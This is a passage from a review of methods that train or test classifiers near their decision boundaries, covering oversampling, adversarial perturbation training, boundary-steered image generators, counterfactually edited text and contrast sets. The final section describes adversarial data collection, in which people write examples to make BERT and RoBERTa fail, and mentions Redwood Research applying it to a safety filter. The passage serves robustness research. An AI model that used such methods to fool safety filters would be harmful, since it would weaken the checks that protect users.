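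Adding rare examples near the boundary tends to push the learned boundary into the common class. This lowers the false negative rate, but *Towards Stable Imbalanced Data Classification via Virtual Big Data Projection* (2020) notes that it can badly reduce precision, because the classifier starts to mistake common examples for rare ones. *BSGAN* (2023) also warns that widening the border region may confuse the classifier. *Kernel-Based Enhanced Oversampling Method for Imbalanced Classification* (2025) instead describes a variant of SMOTE that concentrates new points near the centre of the rare class.

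*Oversampling and Downsampling with Core-Boundary Awareness* (Belhaouari, Kahalan and colleagues, 2025) directly tests the use of border points. It applies 13 existing methods for generating rare examples to the whole rare class and then only to its border points, using seven types of classifier. It reports that using only the border points raised the F score by 4.26% on average, and by up to 10% on 96% of the datasets. One of the 13 methods already favoured border examples, but Borderline-SMOTE was not among them, so the study doesn't show whether its way of choosing border points is better than Borderline-SMOTE's.

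The new rule's definition of a border is also questionable. It selects examples whose average distance to their k nearest neighbours is above a chosen percentile for their class. This measures how isolated an example is, without reference to the other class. In the example above, if only rare neighbours count and k is 2, the most isolated value is 9, which Borderline-SMOTE discards as noise. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from filling sparse areas and have little to do with the boundary.

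Belhaouari and colleagues also tried deleting common examples from dense areas. They claim in their abstract that this can shrink a dataset by up to 90% without losing accuracy, but they give the figure as 25% in their list of contributions.

### Blending two classes into a reject class

An ordinary image classifier must assign every input to one of its classes, even a photograph of something it has never seen. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, added a "dustbin" class for inputs that the network should reject. They made training examples for it as follows:

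1. Take a training image that an ordinary network classifies correctly.
2. Find the most similar image from a different class, using the features in the network's last convolutional layer.
3. Average the two images pixel by pixel.
4. Label the result "dustbin".

An average of a 3 and an 8 then needs no label as either digit. Abbasi and colleagues compared these blends with natural images from outside the task, such as letters for a classifier of digits. They also tested the networks with DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change that moves an image across a network's boundary. They computed the changes on a separately trained network. In this table, an error means that the network neither classified the altered image correctly nor rejected it:

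| Training examples for the reject class | Letters rejected by the digit classifier | Outside photographs rejected by the CIFAR-10 classifier | Errors on altered digits | Errors on altered CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no reject class) | – | – | 98.1% | 43.2% |
| Blends | 48.0% | 5.0% | 12.1% | 40.4% |
| Natural outside images | 99.96% | 95.4% | 83.8% | 22.6% |
| Both | 99.98% | 96.2% | 4.8% | 16.9% |

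Blends gave good protection against small changes to digits. They were almost useless for recognising outside photographs, where nearly all the benefit came from natural images. The comparison somewhat favours natural images, because they came from the same collections as the outside images in the test. Trained with both blends and natural images, the CIFAR-10 classifier also rejected 85% to 92% of images from three collections it had not seen. But a similar classifier for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, rejected only 16% of photographs of house numbers.

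With a reject class and both kinds of example in its training data, the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 8.7% of legitimate test images. Its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.7%, although its errors also fell, from 9.5% to 4.6%. A safety filter with a reject class would still have to block the rejected inputs, allow them or send them to a person.

### Perturbing an input until its label flips

Adversarial training usually pushes images towards the model's boundary with an algorithm called projected gradient descent:

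1. Calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the error.
2. Move every pixel a small step in that direction.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to that limit.
4. Repeat N times, then train on the result with the original label.

If the image's margin is smaller than ε, the change will often move it across the model's boundary. The original label should remain correct, since developers choose ε so that people would barely notice the change. This makes the labels much more reliable than in interpolation, but the new examples must stay very close to the old ones.

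Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write in *BulletTrain* that training with these N repeated steps, where N is between 7 and 20, takes roughly N times as much computation as ordinary training. They tried using most of this computation on examples near the model's current boundary. They divided training images into three groups: outliers, which the network already misclassifies; boundary examples, which it classifies correctly until they are perturbed; and robust examples, which it classifies correctly either way.

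In a test on handwritten digits, each group was left unperturbed in turn. When every image was perturbed with seven steps, robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, was 90.6%. It never exceeded 40% when boundary examples were left unperturbed. Leaving robust examples unperturbed reduced the best result to 89.2%, while leaving outliers unperturbed raised it by about one percentage point. Most of the benefit evidently came from perturbing the boundary examples.

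That experiment identified the groups by perturbing the images, which saves no computation. BulletTrain estimates them from the network's confidence on the unperturbed images, which training has to compute anyway. On CIFAR-10, it treated about 28% of images as boundary examples and used ten perturbation steps on each, two on each robust example and none on outliers. Compared with TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, training was 2.2 times faster, robust accuracy fell from 56.6% to 56.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.9% to 85.9%.

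Hua and colleagues also compared BulletTrain with a faster method that gives every image the same small number of steps. When both methods cut training time to a third, robust accuracy was 55.9% with BulletTrain and 50.6% with the uniform method. For the same amount of computation, concentrating on the model's boundary was therefore better than spreading it evenly. Both methods still trained on all the original images, so the result doesn't support discarding the easy ones.

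### Steering a generator towards uncertain images

A generative model can produce images that are further from the existing data. Boundary Conditional GAN, from Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images of a requested class and a second network tries to distinguish them from real ones. Sun and colleagues added a term to the loss that the generator minimises:

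generator loss = usual loss + β × KL(U ‖ P(y|x))

P(y|x) is the class probabilities that an already trained classifier assigns to image x, U gives every class the same probability, and KL measures how far apart the two are. With two classes, the added term is 0 when the classifier gives each class 50%, 0.51 when its probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 1.61 when they are 99% and 1%. The usual loss keeps the images realistic, and β controls how strongly the added term pushes the generator towards images near the classifier's boundary. The classifier then continues training on these images, each labelled with the class requested from the generator.

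On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report an accuracy of 80.9% on unaltered images and at least 80.2% under every attack they tried. Those figures are hard to believe, because attacks that barely reduce accuracy may have failed for technical reasons. Sun and colleagues also describe earlier defences that seemed strong until researchers designed attacks specifically against them. Two years later, the TRADES network in the BulletTrain experiments reached only 56.6% on the same dataset.

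Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, used a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Their method, Deliberate Practice, trains a classifier entirely on synthetic images:

1. Generate an initial set of images from the names of the classes.
2. Train the classifier until its accuracy on a small set of real photographs stops improving.
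3. Generate more images. At each step of removing noise, adjust the image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's entropy, the measure of uncertainty described above.
4. Add the new images to the training set, resume training and return to step 2.

A coefficient ω sets the strength of the adjustment in step 3, and with ω = 0 the diffusion model generates images as usual. At every dataset size, classifiers trained with Deliberate Practice were more accurate on real photographs than classifiers trained for the same number of iterations on ordinary synthetic images, all generated in advance. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Deliberate Practice matched the ordinary method's best result with 400,000 images instead of 3 million. On the full set of 1,000 classes, it did better with 640,000 images than the ordinary method did with 13 million.

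This is better evidence for targeting than most because it compares equal numbers of targeted and broad examples. Steering makes each image take 1.82 times as long to generate, but the extra time is small compared with those savings. Part of the gain could come from adding the data in stages, but steering also helped in a separate experiment that added 130,000 images all at once. In that experiment, generating up to 2.4 million ordinary images and keeping the 130,000 most uncertain ones also helped, but the gain was smaller and required about five times as much computation.

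Real photographs still worked far better as training data. In a longer run, Deliberate Practice reached 55.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 9.1 million synthetic images, while training on 1.3 million real images reached 82.6%.

The images also changed as the classifier improved. Early in training, steering produced school buses in odd colours or shades of grey. Later it produced buses with unusual shapes, seen from unusual angles. A grey school bus is close to the boundary of a classifier that relies on colour, but it is plainly a school bus. Such boundary examples are ideal because they are near the model's boundary but far from the true one, so their labels are reliable.

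### Wrong labels and the case for clearer examples

Uncertainty alone can't distinguish a grey bus from an image that is half bus and half lorry. Both raise the classifier's entropy, and both are labelled "bus" because the generator was asked for a bus. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the strength of steering, probably because the most uncertain images included harmful outliers.

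Boundary Conditional GAN had a similar problem. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.2% to 97.7% on handwritten digits and from 90.9% to 85.4% on small pictures of clothing, even though Sun and colleagues mixed in ordinary training examples to limit the drop. They attribute it to generated images that don't match their labels.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) gives a theoretical result that favours synthetic data further from the boundary. The result covers two equally common classes whose points form round clouds of the same spread, centred at μ and −μ. The best boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. The learner first averages the real examples, reversing the sign of those in the negative class, to get a rough linear classifier. It uses this classifier to label the synthetic points,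 then averages the real and synthetic points together to get the final classifier.

If the synthetic clouds are centred at cμ and −cμ, the final classifier's error falls as c increases. The number of synthetic points sufficient for a given robust accuracy is proportional to 1/c, so doubling the distance between the clouds halves that number. In a simulation with 100 coordinates and ten synthetic points, accuracy was 75.6% for c = 0.5, 88.7% for c = 1 and 94.0% for c = 1.5.

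Distance from the boundary helps in this model for two reasons. The rough classifier mislabels fewer distant points. Averaging also gives those points more influence, and moving the clouds apart strengthens the signal without increasing the noise. The result depends on the clouds being symmetric around the true boundary, so whoever generates the data must already know roughly where it is.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. They also analyse a linear classifier, but every label in their model is correct, and the learner minimises squared error instead of taking an average. Under these assumptions, keeping only the examples near a reference classifier's boundary reduces the number needed for a given accuracy, unless the selection is too strict. The two results are compatible because examples near a boundary can be very informative if their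 labels are correct, while a learner that labels its own data does better with examples far from it.

Steering image generation towards clearer examples made little difference. Ouyang and colleagues modified a diffusion model to push images apart in a network's feature space, then used the images in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 50.4% with no synthetic images, 59.9% with a million ordinary ones and 60.0% with a million modified ones, so nearly all the gain came from having more images. With another diffusion model, the modification raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points at a million images and lowered it by 0.1 at 50,000.

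### From small perturbations to natural shifts

In the experiments with a reject class, robustness to small perturbations from one attack did not carry over to other kinds of input. Abbasi and colleagues trained one version of their CIFAR-10 classifier to reject images altered by a simple gradient attack. It rejected every test image altered by that attack or closely related ones, but only 1.5% of those altered by a different kind of attack and 0.8% of the photographs from outside the task.

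That test measured rejection, and the results for correct classification could differ. Hua and colleagues used BulletTrain to train against artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, and augmenting only the 35% of images nearest the boundary preserved the full accuracy of 88.8%. But they trained separate networks for corruptions and for adversarial perturbations, and tested neither on photographs from a new source. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues included such a test in their perturbation experiments, so these studies leave open whether adversarial training helps with natural shifts.

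Deliberate Practice provides more recent evidence, although its generated images differ from real ones by much more than a small perturbation. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifier on four shifted collections and compared it with one that another team had trained on 64 million ordinary synthetic images:

| Test images | 1.3 million real photographs | 64 million ordinary synthetic images | Deliberate Practice, 9.1 million images |
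|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 82.6% | 54.0% | 55.1% |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 70.9% | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| Sketches | 32.5% | 32.4% | 36.0% |
| Art and other renditions | 44.6% | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| Photographs chosen because they fool networks | 29.4% | 9.4% | 13.4% |

Deliberate Practice led by 3 to 5 points on the shifted collections, compared with about one point on the original test. The 100-class results are less consistent. Deliberate Practice beat the best earlier synthetic-data classifier by 9 to 17 points on three of the shifted collections, but scored 66.3% on the newly collected photographs, against 72.3% for the earlier classifier. Differences between the teams' training methods could account for some of these gaps.

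On art and other renditions, classifiers trained on either synthetic dataset did better than the one trained on real photographs, so much of their advantage must come from the variety of images the generator can produce. On newly collected photographs, the classifier trained on real photographs scored more than 20 points higher than the one trained with Deliberate Practice, even though it had a seventh as many training images.

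## Texts edited just enough to change the label

Changing a few words can turn a clearly negative film review into a clearly positive one. The original and the revision are called a counterfactual pair. The true boundary lies somewhere between them, but people can label both without hesitation. This avoids the problem with an image halfway between a bus and a lorry, which has no reliable label.

### Revising reviews and sentences

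Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise 2,440 film reviews from the website IMDb. Each worker had to make the opposite label apply, keep the review coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. An invented pair shows the kind of edit they wanted:

- Negative: "A slow horror film that wastes its excellent cast on a predictable script."
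- Positive: "A tense horror film that gives its excellent cast an unpredictable script."

They did the same for natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For each of the other two labels, workers wrote one revision that changed only the premise and one that changed only the hypothesis, so every original produced four revisions. The training set had about 1,670 originals and 6,664 revisions, and other workers checked the labels. Workers took roughly five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence, and the whole project cost $10,778.

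The table shows accuracy on film reviews for two of the classifiers. The LSTM is an older kind of network trained only on these reviews, while BERT is a language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

| Training reviews | LSTM on originals | LSTM on revisions | BERT on originals | BERT on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revisions | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
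| Both, 3,400 in all | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The original reviews and the revised reviews evidently each contain their own shortcuts. Linear classifiers trained on either set alone gave a lot of weight to words such as "romantic" and "horror". If most horror reviews are negative, most of their revisions are positive, so a rule learned from one set gives wrong answers on the other. When Kaushik and colleagues combined the two sets, these words stopped predicting the label.

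The results for natural language inference were worse. BERT trained on the originals scored 72.2% on original sentence pairs but 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise, where guessing would get about a third right. Training on 500,000 originals raised accuracy on the revised pairs only to 54.3%. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 69.0% of the original pairs right, although the answer is supposed to depend on both sentences.

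BERT could tell an original review from a revised one 77.3% of the time, so a classifier trained and tested on revisions may score well partly because it has learned the workers' editing habits.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used the same kind of edit purely for testing. Experts on a dataset took examples from its test set and made small changes that usually altered the correct label. Gardner and colleagues define the local boundary around an input x as the set of all inputs x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, together with their correct labels, where d is a measure of distance. This set describes the true boundary, and a contrast set is a sample from it. In practice, the experts judged for themselves which changes were small.

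They left models out of the editing so that one model's weaknesses would not determine what the sets tested. For most of the ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues then tested models that were at or near the best available in 2020. Five of the results, as percentages:

| Task | Original test examples | Edited examples | Sets with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
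| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Statements about two photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching phrases to the right word (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited examples were not much harder for people. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on them than on the originals.

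The last column, which the paper calls contrast consistency, is lower partly because a set counts only if every answer in it is right. If errors were independent, consistency for film reviews would be 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, which is close to the actual figure. For attaching phrases, it would be about 30%, but the parser scored only 17.3%. In "She watched the bird with binoculars", "with binoculars" belongs with "watched", but in "She watched the bird with blue feathers", "with blue feathers" belongs with "bird". The parser usually attached the phrase to the same word in both sentences of a pair, so it got one right and the other wrong.

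A low score on a contrast set shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong near those examples, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the boundary is right, because nobody can label every input near an example.

### Why the pairs should remove shortcuts

Suppose a training set has 50 negative reviews, 20 of which contain the word "horror", and 50 positive reviews, 5 of which do. A review that contains the word is then negative 80% of the time. Editors change each of the 100 reviews just enough to reverse its label, leaving "horror" wherever it appears. Together, the original and edited reviews include 25 negative and 25 positive ones that contain "horror", so the word no longer predicts the label.

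The same happens to every feature that the editors leave alone, even if nobody has noticed that it is a shortcut. In the earlier shape and colour example, suppose an editor changes the shape in all 1,000 pictures but keeps the colours. There are then 1,000 matching pictures and 1,000 conflicting ones, so colour is useless for predicting the label. The editor only has to know that shape determines the label. HaloGuard, a safety classifier covered later, uses the same idea with pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

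Kaushik and colleagues found some support for this in text from other sources. They compared training on 1,700 originals and their revisions with training on 3,400 originals, so both training sets were the same size. BERT trained on the pairs scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, against 80.0% for BERT trained on originals alone. The scores were 82.9% and 79.3% on Twitter posts, and 89.4% and 85.3% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of classifier and these three sources, classifiers trained on the pairs were more accurate in 14 of 15 comparisons. On original film reviews, BERT was slightly less accurate with the pairs (88.5%) than without them (90.2%).

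### The same comparison for inference

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran an equal-quantity test on the inference data. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT but pretrained on more text, on three sets:

- the full edited set of 8,300 examples, including the originals
- 8,300 ordinary examples from SNLI, the dataset that supplied the originals
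- the 1,700 originals alone

They trained 20 models on each training set, with varying settings, and drew five different samples of ordinary examples. They tested the models on examples from MNLI, an inference dataset with premises from ten varied sources, whereas SNLI's premises all describe scenes.

Models trained on the edited set did better on MNLI than those trained on only the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on an ordinary set of the same size. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a revision repeats most of its original and so adds little new language. The ordinary set contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, the edited set 42,500 and the originals 21,500.

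Results on sets of deliberately difficult examples were mostly similar, except on a set that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the correct answer, but words such as "no" and "not" often signal a contradiction in SNLI. Adding thousands of targeted examples had strengthened the models' reliance on this cue, and models trained on the edited set did worse on this set than models trained on the ordinary set or on the 1,700 originals alone.

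Edits could still be worth buying if they were much cheaper than new examples. Huang and colleagues cite Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), who edited yes-or-no reading questions and found little benefit when they held both quantity and cost equal. If workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

### What the editors leave unchanged

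Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the disappointing results to what the edits miss. For example, the premise "Two men are repairing a bicycle in the rain" entails the hypothesis "Two men are repairing something". An editor can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "repairing" to "painting", but changing "Two" to "Five" would also work.

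If every editor changes the verb, the number words appear equally often with both labels. The model then learns that these words predict nothing, just as it does with "horror" in the film reviews. It could therefore miss the contradiction in "Five men are repairing something", which a model trained on ordinary examples might have caught.

An editor can usually change a text's label in several different ways. Kaushik and colleagues compared two workers' revisions of the same review and found that both workers had changed only about a quarter of the places that either had changed.

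Joshi and He prove the point for a linear classifier. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has three groups of features:

- x₁, causes of the label that the editors change
- x₂, causes of the label that they leave alone
- x₃, shortcuts

Each group of features equals the label y times a fixed vector (μ₁, μ₂ or μ₃), plus random noise. An edit flips the label and moves x₁ to the average for the other class. The learner fits its weights by least squares, so a group gets no weight if it is uncorrelated with both the label and the other useful features.

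Across the original texts, the average of y times x₂ is μ₂. Each revision keeps x₂ the same but flips the sign of y, so the average across the revisions is −μ₂. The two averages cancel, and the learner gives x₂ a weight of zero. The shortcuts in x₃ cancel in the same way, which is the purpose of the method. If the editors change every cause, x₂ is empty and the learner finds the ideal rule.

How much this costs depends on a, the share of the causes' total squared strength that belongs to the features the editors change. Suppose the causes and the shortcuts are equally strong, with squared strengths and noise variances all equal to 1, and the shortcuts stop predicting the label in the test data. Measuring error as the average squared difference from the ideal rule's output, the equations give:

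- originals only: error = 1/6, or about 0.17
- originals and revisions: error = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

If a is 1, the second error is zero. If a is 0.25, it is 0.30, nearly twice the error without edits. The two errors are equal when a is 0.5. Joshi and He put this break-even point at about 0.77, which doesn't follow from their equations as printed. With either value, revisions that change only a small part of what determines the label increase the error.

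Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion with a different linear method, and their formula also gives a break-even point of 0.5 under these assumptions. Let E, U and S be the strengths of the edited causes, the unedited causes and the shortcuts. Edited data brings the classifier closer to the ideal rule when

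U² / E² < S² / (E² + U²)

With E = 3, U = 1 and S = 2, the left side is 0.11 and the right side is 0.4, so the edits help. With E = 1 and U = 3, the left side is 9, so the edits hurt. Fan and colleagues argue that a simple task such as judging sentiment has relatively few causes, so editors cover most of them, while inference has many more. This would explain why edited data did better for reviews but not for inference in tests that used equal amounts of data.

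### Variety of edits and size of dataset

Joshi and He tested their account by sorting the inference edits into types. Each edited training set had 700 originals and 700 revisions of a single type, and they compared these sets with 1,400 ordinary examples. They then measured RoBERTa's accuracy on different types of edit:

| Training set | Words replaced | Words inserted | Numbers changed | Negation changed |
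|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on one narrow type of edit improved performance on that type but hurt it on the others. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases did better on other types, probably because this category is broad and overlaps with the rest. The pattern was weaker for yes-or-no reading questions, where training on edits that replaced words beat training on ordinary data for every type of edited question in the test.

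In another experiment, Joshi and He kept the inference training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types in it. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and with all the types included, it was higher than with ordinary data.

Edited data kept that advantage only below roughly 2,000 examples. Above that, ordinary data of the same size did better. Joshi and He think this is because new ordinary examples keep introducing new causes of the label, while workers keep making the same few kinds of edit. The test by Huang and colleagues used 8,300 examples, well above the 2,000 mark. For the reading questions, adding more edited data lowered the score on questions from another source.

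Better pretraining also reduced the benefit. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. A model pretrained on more text may already detect many of the features that the edits highlight.

The edits also made the negation shortcut worse, because an even larger share of hypotheses containing words such as "not" were contradictions in the revised set. On MNLI examples where a hypothesis contained such a word but was not a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. An editor asked for the smallest possible change may well add "not", and a classifier can then learn to associate the word with contradiction.

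### Looser rewrites

If minimal edits are too alike, larger rewrites might work better. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, generated them in three steps:

1. Extract the words that carry the content of a review sentence, such as "film", "cast" and "script".
2. Take a small language model, GPT-2, trained further only on text with the opposite sentiment.
3. Have it write a new sentence that includes the extracted words, starting either from the first word of the original or from its longest neutral opening.

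They then trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences in each condition. In the edited conditions, 2,203 of these were rewrites or edits and the rest were originals. The figures are average accuracies over 30 runs, and the row for looser rewrites uses the version with a neutral opening:

| Source of the 2,203 | IMDb contrast sets | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all originals | 86.9% | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
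| Automatic replacement with antonyms | 89.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Looser rewrites | 90.0% | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Crowd workers' edits | 92.8% | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

The looser rewrites beat the antonyms throughout, but outside film reviews they beat ordinary data by at most 1.5 points. Some of that advantage may have come from the generator, which was trained on a separate collection of film reviews that the ordinary condition didn't use.

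The rewrites also had unreliable labels. When Howard and colleagues checked 50 of those with a neutral opening, only about half had changed sentiment. They still helped, which suggests that some of the benefit came from extra variety and not from the flipped label. Even so, rewrites closer to the original generally gave better results on contrast sets and data from other sources than looser ones, and rewrites without the required content words did worse on almost every test.

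As the number of rewrites increased from 4,732 to 7,489, accuracy on contrast sets kept rising, but accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off.

### Questions written by larger language models

In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) moved further from minimal edits. The model they were training had to answer questions by selecting words from a passage. For each training question, their system retrieved a related passage, and a language model with 6 to 20 billion parameters wrote a new question and answer for it. Filtering out questions that couldn't be answered from their passages left about 50,000 to 70,000 examples, depending on the method.

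They added these to SQuAD, a standard set of such questions, trained RoBERTa on the result and tested it on six other datasets. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 1.9 to 4.2 points on average, depending on which model wrote the questions. An earlier method that made smaller changes raised it by 2.9 points. Accuracy improved most on trivia questions, from 39.1% to 48.1%, and hardly at all on questions about news articles.

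Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the gains to more diverse questions, but their figures only partly support this. By most of their measures, the two Flan models generated the most diverse questions, yet the gain was 4.1 points with one and 3.0 with the other, about the same as with the earlier method.

The main comparison is also between training on SQuAD alone and training on SQuAD plus tens of thousands of new examples, so an unknown part of the gain came from having more data. The new questions use new passages, so adding them is at least as much like broadening coverage as like adding counterfactual pairs.

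### Training methods that use the pairing

Another response is to keep the minimal edits and change how the model learns from them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, show why ordinary training concentrates on the edited words. Let r be a feature of the original, r′ the edited version and c a feature that stays the same. A simple classifier gives the two texts these scores:

original: w₁r + w₂c

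revision: w₁r′ + w₂c

The two texts' scores differ by w₁(r − r′). The weight on the unchanged feature, w₂, cancels out, so increasing w₁ is the easiest way to separate the pair.

PairCFR places each original and its revision in the same training batch and adds a contrastive loss. This loss compares the network's internal representations of all the texts in the batch. It pulls texts with the same label together and pushes texts with different labels apart:

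total loss = λ × contrastive loss + (1 − λ) × classification loss

An original text differs from its revision only in the edited words, but it differs from the other texts in the batch in many ways, so separating it from them requires a wider range of features. A larger batch puts less emphasis on the edit relative to these other differences.

Qiu and colleagues tested this with four pretrained models on the reviews and inference sentences from Kaushik and colleagues. They gave the methods that used no edited data as many training examples as the methods that did. PairCFR did best on three of the four outside datasets for each task, although some of the improvements were slight. Ordinary training on edited data still did badly in some cases. For sentiment with T5, it did worse than a method that used only unedited reviews.

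Fan and colleagues added two constraints to training. One favours features that predict the label in both the originals and the revisions. The other keeps the representation of the shared features similar within each pair. They report gains of 1.0% to 5.9% on data from other sources.

### Tests with current language models

Language models can now write the edits, which removes most of the cost of crowd workers, but the problem with inference remains. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) describes experiments on XNLI, a multilingual inference dataset, in which classifiers were tested on a new kind of input, edited examples labelled by people. Adding edits written by language models to the training data made the classifiers less robust overall, with a consistent drop in English, although training on edits in several languages helped for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. On SIB200, a topic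 classification dataset, the edits generally improved robustness in every language.

This again suggests that the benefit depends on the task, and that a better writer doesn't necessarily cover more of the causes.

Results for sentiment analysis remain more favourable. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, a 2026 paper on opinions about particular features of a product or service, reports that adding generated edits to the training data raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% on the ordinary test and from 62.8% to 74.6% on counterfactual pairs. Training with edits from a simple prompt, without the paper's extra checks, gave 68.7% accuracy on the pairs. As in the 2019 experiments, most of the gain was on test examples of the same kind as the added training data.

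These experiments provide little evidence on whether edits help more than an equal number of new examples. They usually compare a model trained on the original data with one trained on the same data plus edits, so the second model has more examples. *iFlip* (2026) and *Macro* (2026) both use this design, and *Macro* applies it to Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model. A fair test would have the language model that wrote the edits also write an equal number of new, unpaired examples. Those now cost about as little as the edits, so the comparison that Huang and colleagues made with crowd workers' data matters at least as much for generated data.

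## Examples written by people to fool a language model

In adversarial data collection, people write examples meant to make a particular model fail, and they see its answers as they work. The experts who wrote contrast sets did not see any model's answers. Researchers hope that the model's mistakes show where its boundary is wrong and that training on them corrects it. Redwood Research later used this method to try to reduce a safety filter's failures to nearly zero. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers ran several controlled tests of training on such examples, using language models far smaller than today's.

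### The collection loop

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected natural language inference examples in three rounds. Each round went as follows:

1. A writer receives a premise and a target label, such as contradiction, and writes a hypothesis to match.
2. The model answers, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
3. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in the later ones. If it is wrong, the writer suggests why.
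4. Two other people check each apparent error, and a third breaks any tie.
5. The team trains a new model on all the examples so far, together with existing datasets, and starts the next round with new premises.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
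| Apparent errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Confirmed errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average attempts per confirmed error | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The first two rounds used premises from Wikipedia. The third added news, fiction, transcripts and instructions, which explains why the error rate rose slightly. On Wikipedia premises alone, the rate of confirmed errors fell to 6.9%. The team also switched to a stronger network after the first round, so the large drop in errors that followed can't be credited to that round's examples alone.

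In the second and third rounds, about half of the apparent errors failed the check. When a writer's label is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so a search for errors also collects wrong labels. The model answered more than 80% of the examples correctly, and these went into the training set unchecked, so most of the training data consists of unsuccessful attempts to fool a model.

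Nie and colleagues also compared two training sets of equal size for RoBERTa: the ordinary examples in SNLI and MNLI, and the same set with some examples replaced by adversarial ones. The replacement raised accuracy on the three rounds' development sets from 48.0% to 73.3%, from 24.8% to 42.4%, and from 31.1% to 40.5%. Accuracy went from 93.2% to 93.3% on SNLI and stayed at 90.8% on MNLI's main set. Nie and colleagues conclude that adversarial data is more efficient than ordinary data, but in this comparison only the results on the adversarial development sets support that.

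Adding the adversarial data helped somewhat on tests from other researchers. RoBERTa's accuracy on a set of numerical reasoning problems rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its accuracy on sets about negation and word overlap hardly changed. The writers had often used numerical reasoning to fool the model, and it appeared in 38% of the first-round examples that the team analysed. The model trained with the adversarial data also had about 163,000 more examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of targeting from that of quantity.

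### How far the errors lie from the model's boundary

The writer's task ends, and the writer earns the same bonus, whether the model is wrong by a narrow margin or a wide one. For example, if the correct label is entailment, a model that gives entailment 48% and neutral 50% is narrowly wrong. If it instead gives entailment 2% and neutral 96%, it is confidently wrong, and the example lies far from the model's own boundary.

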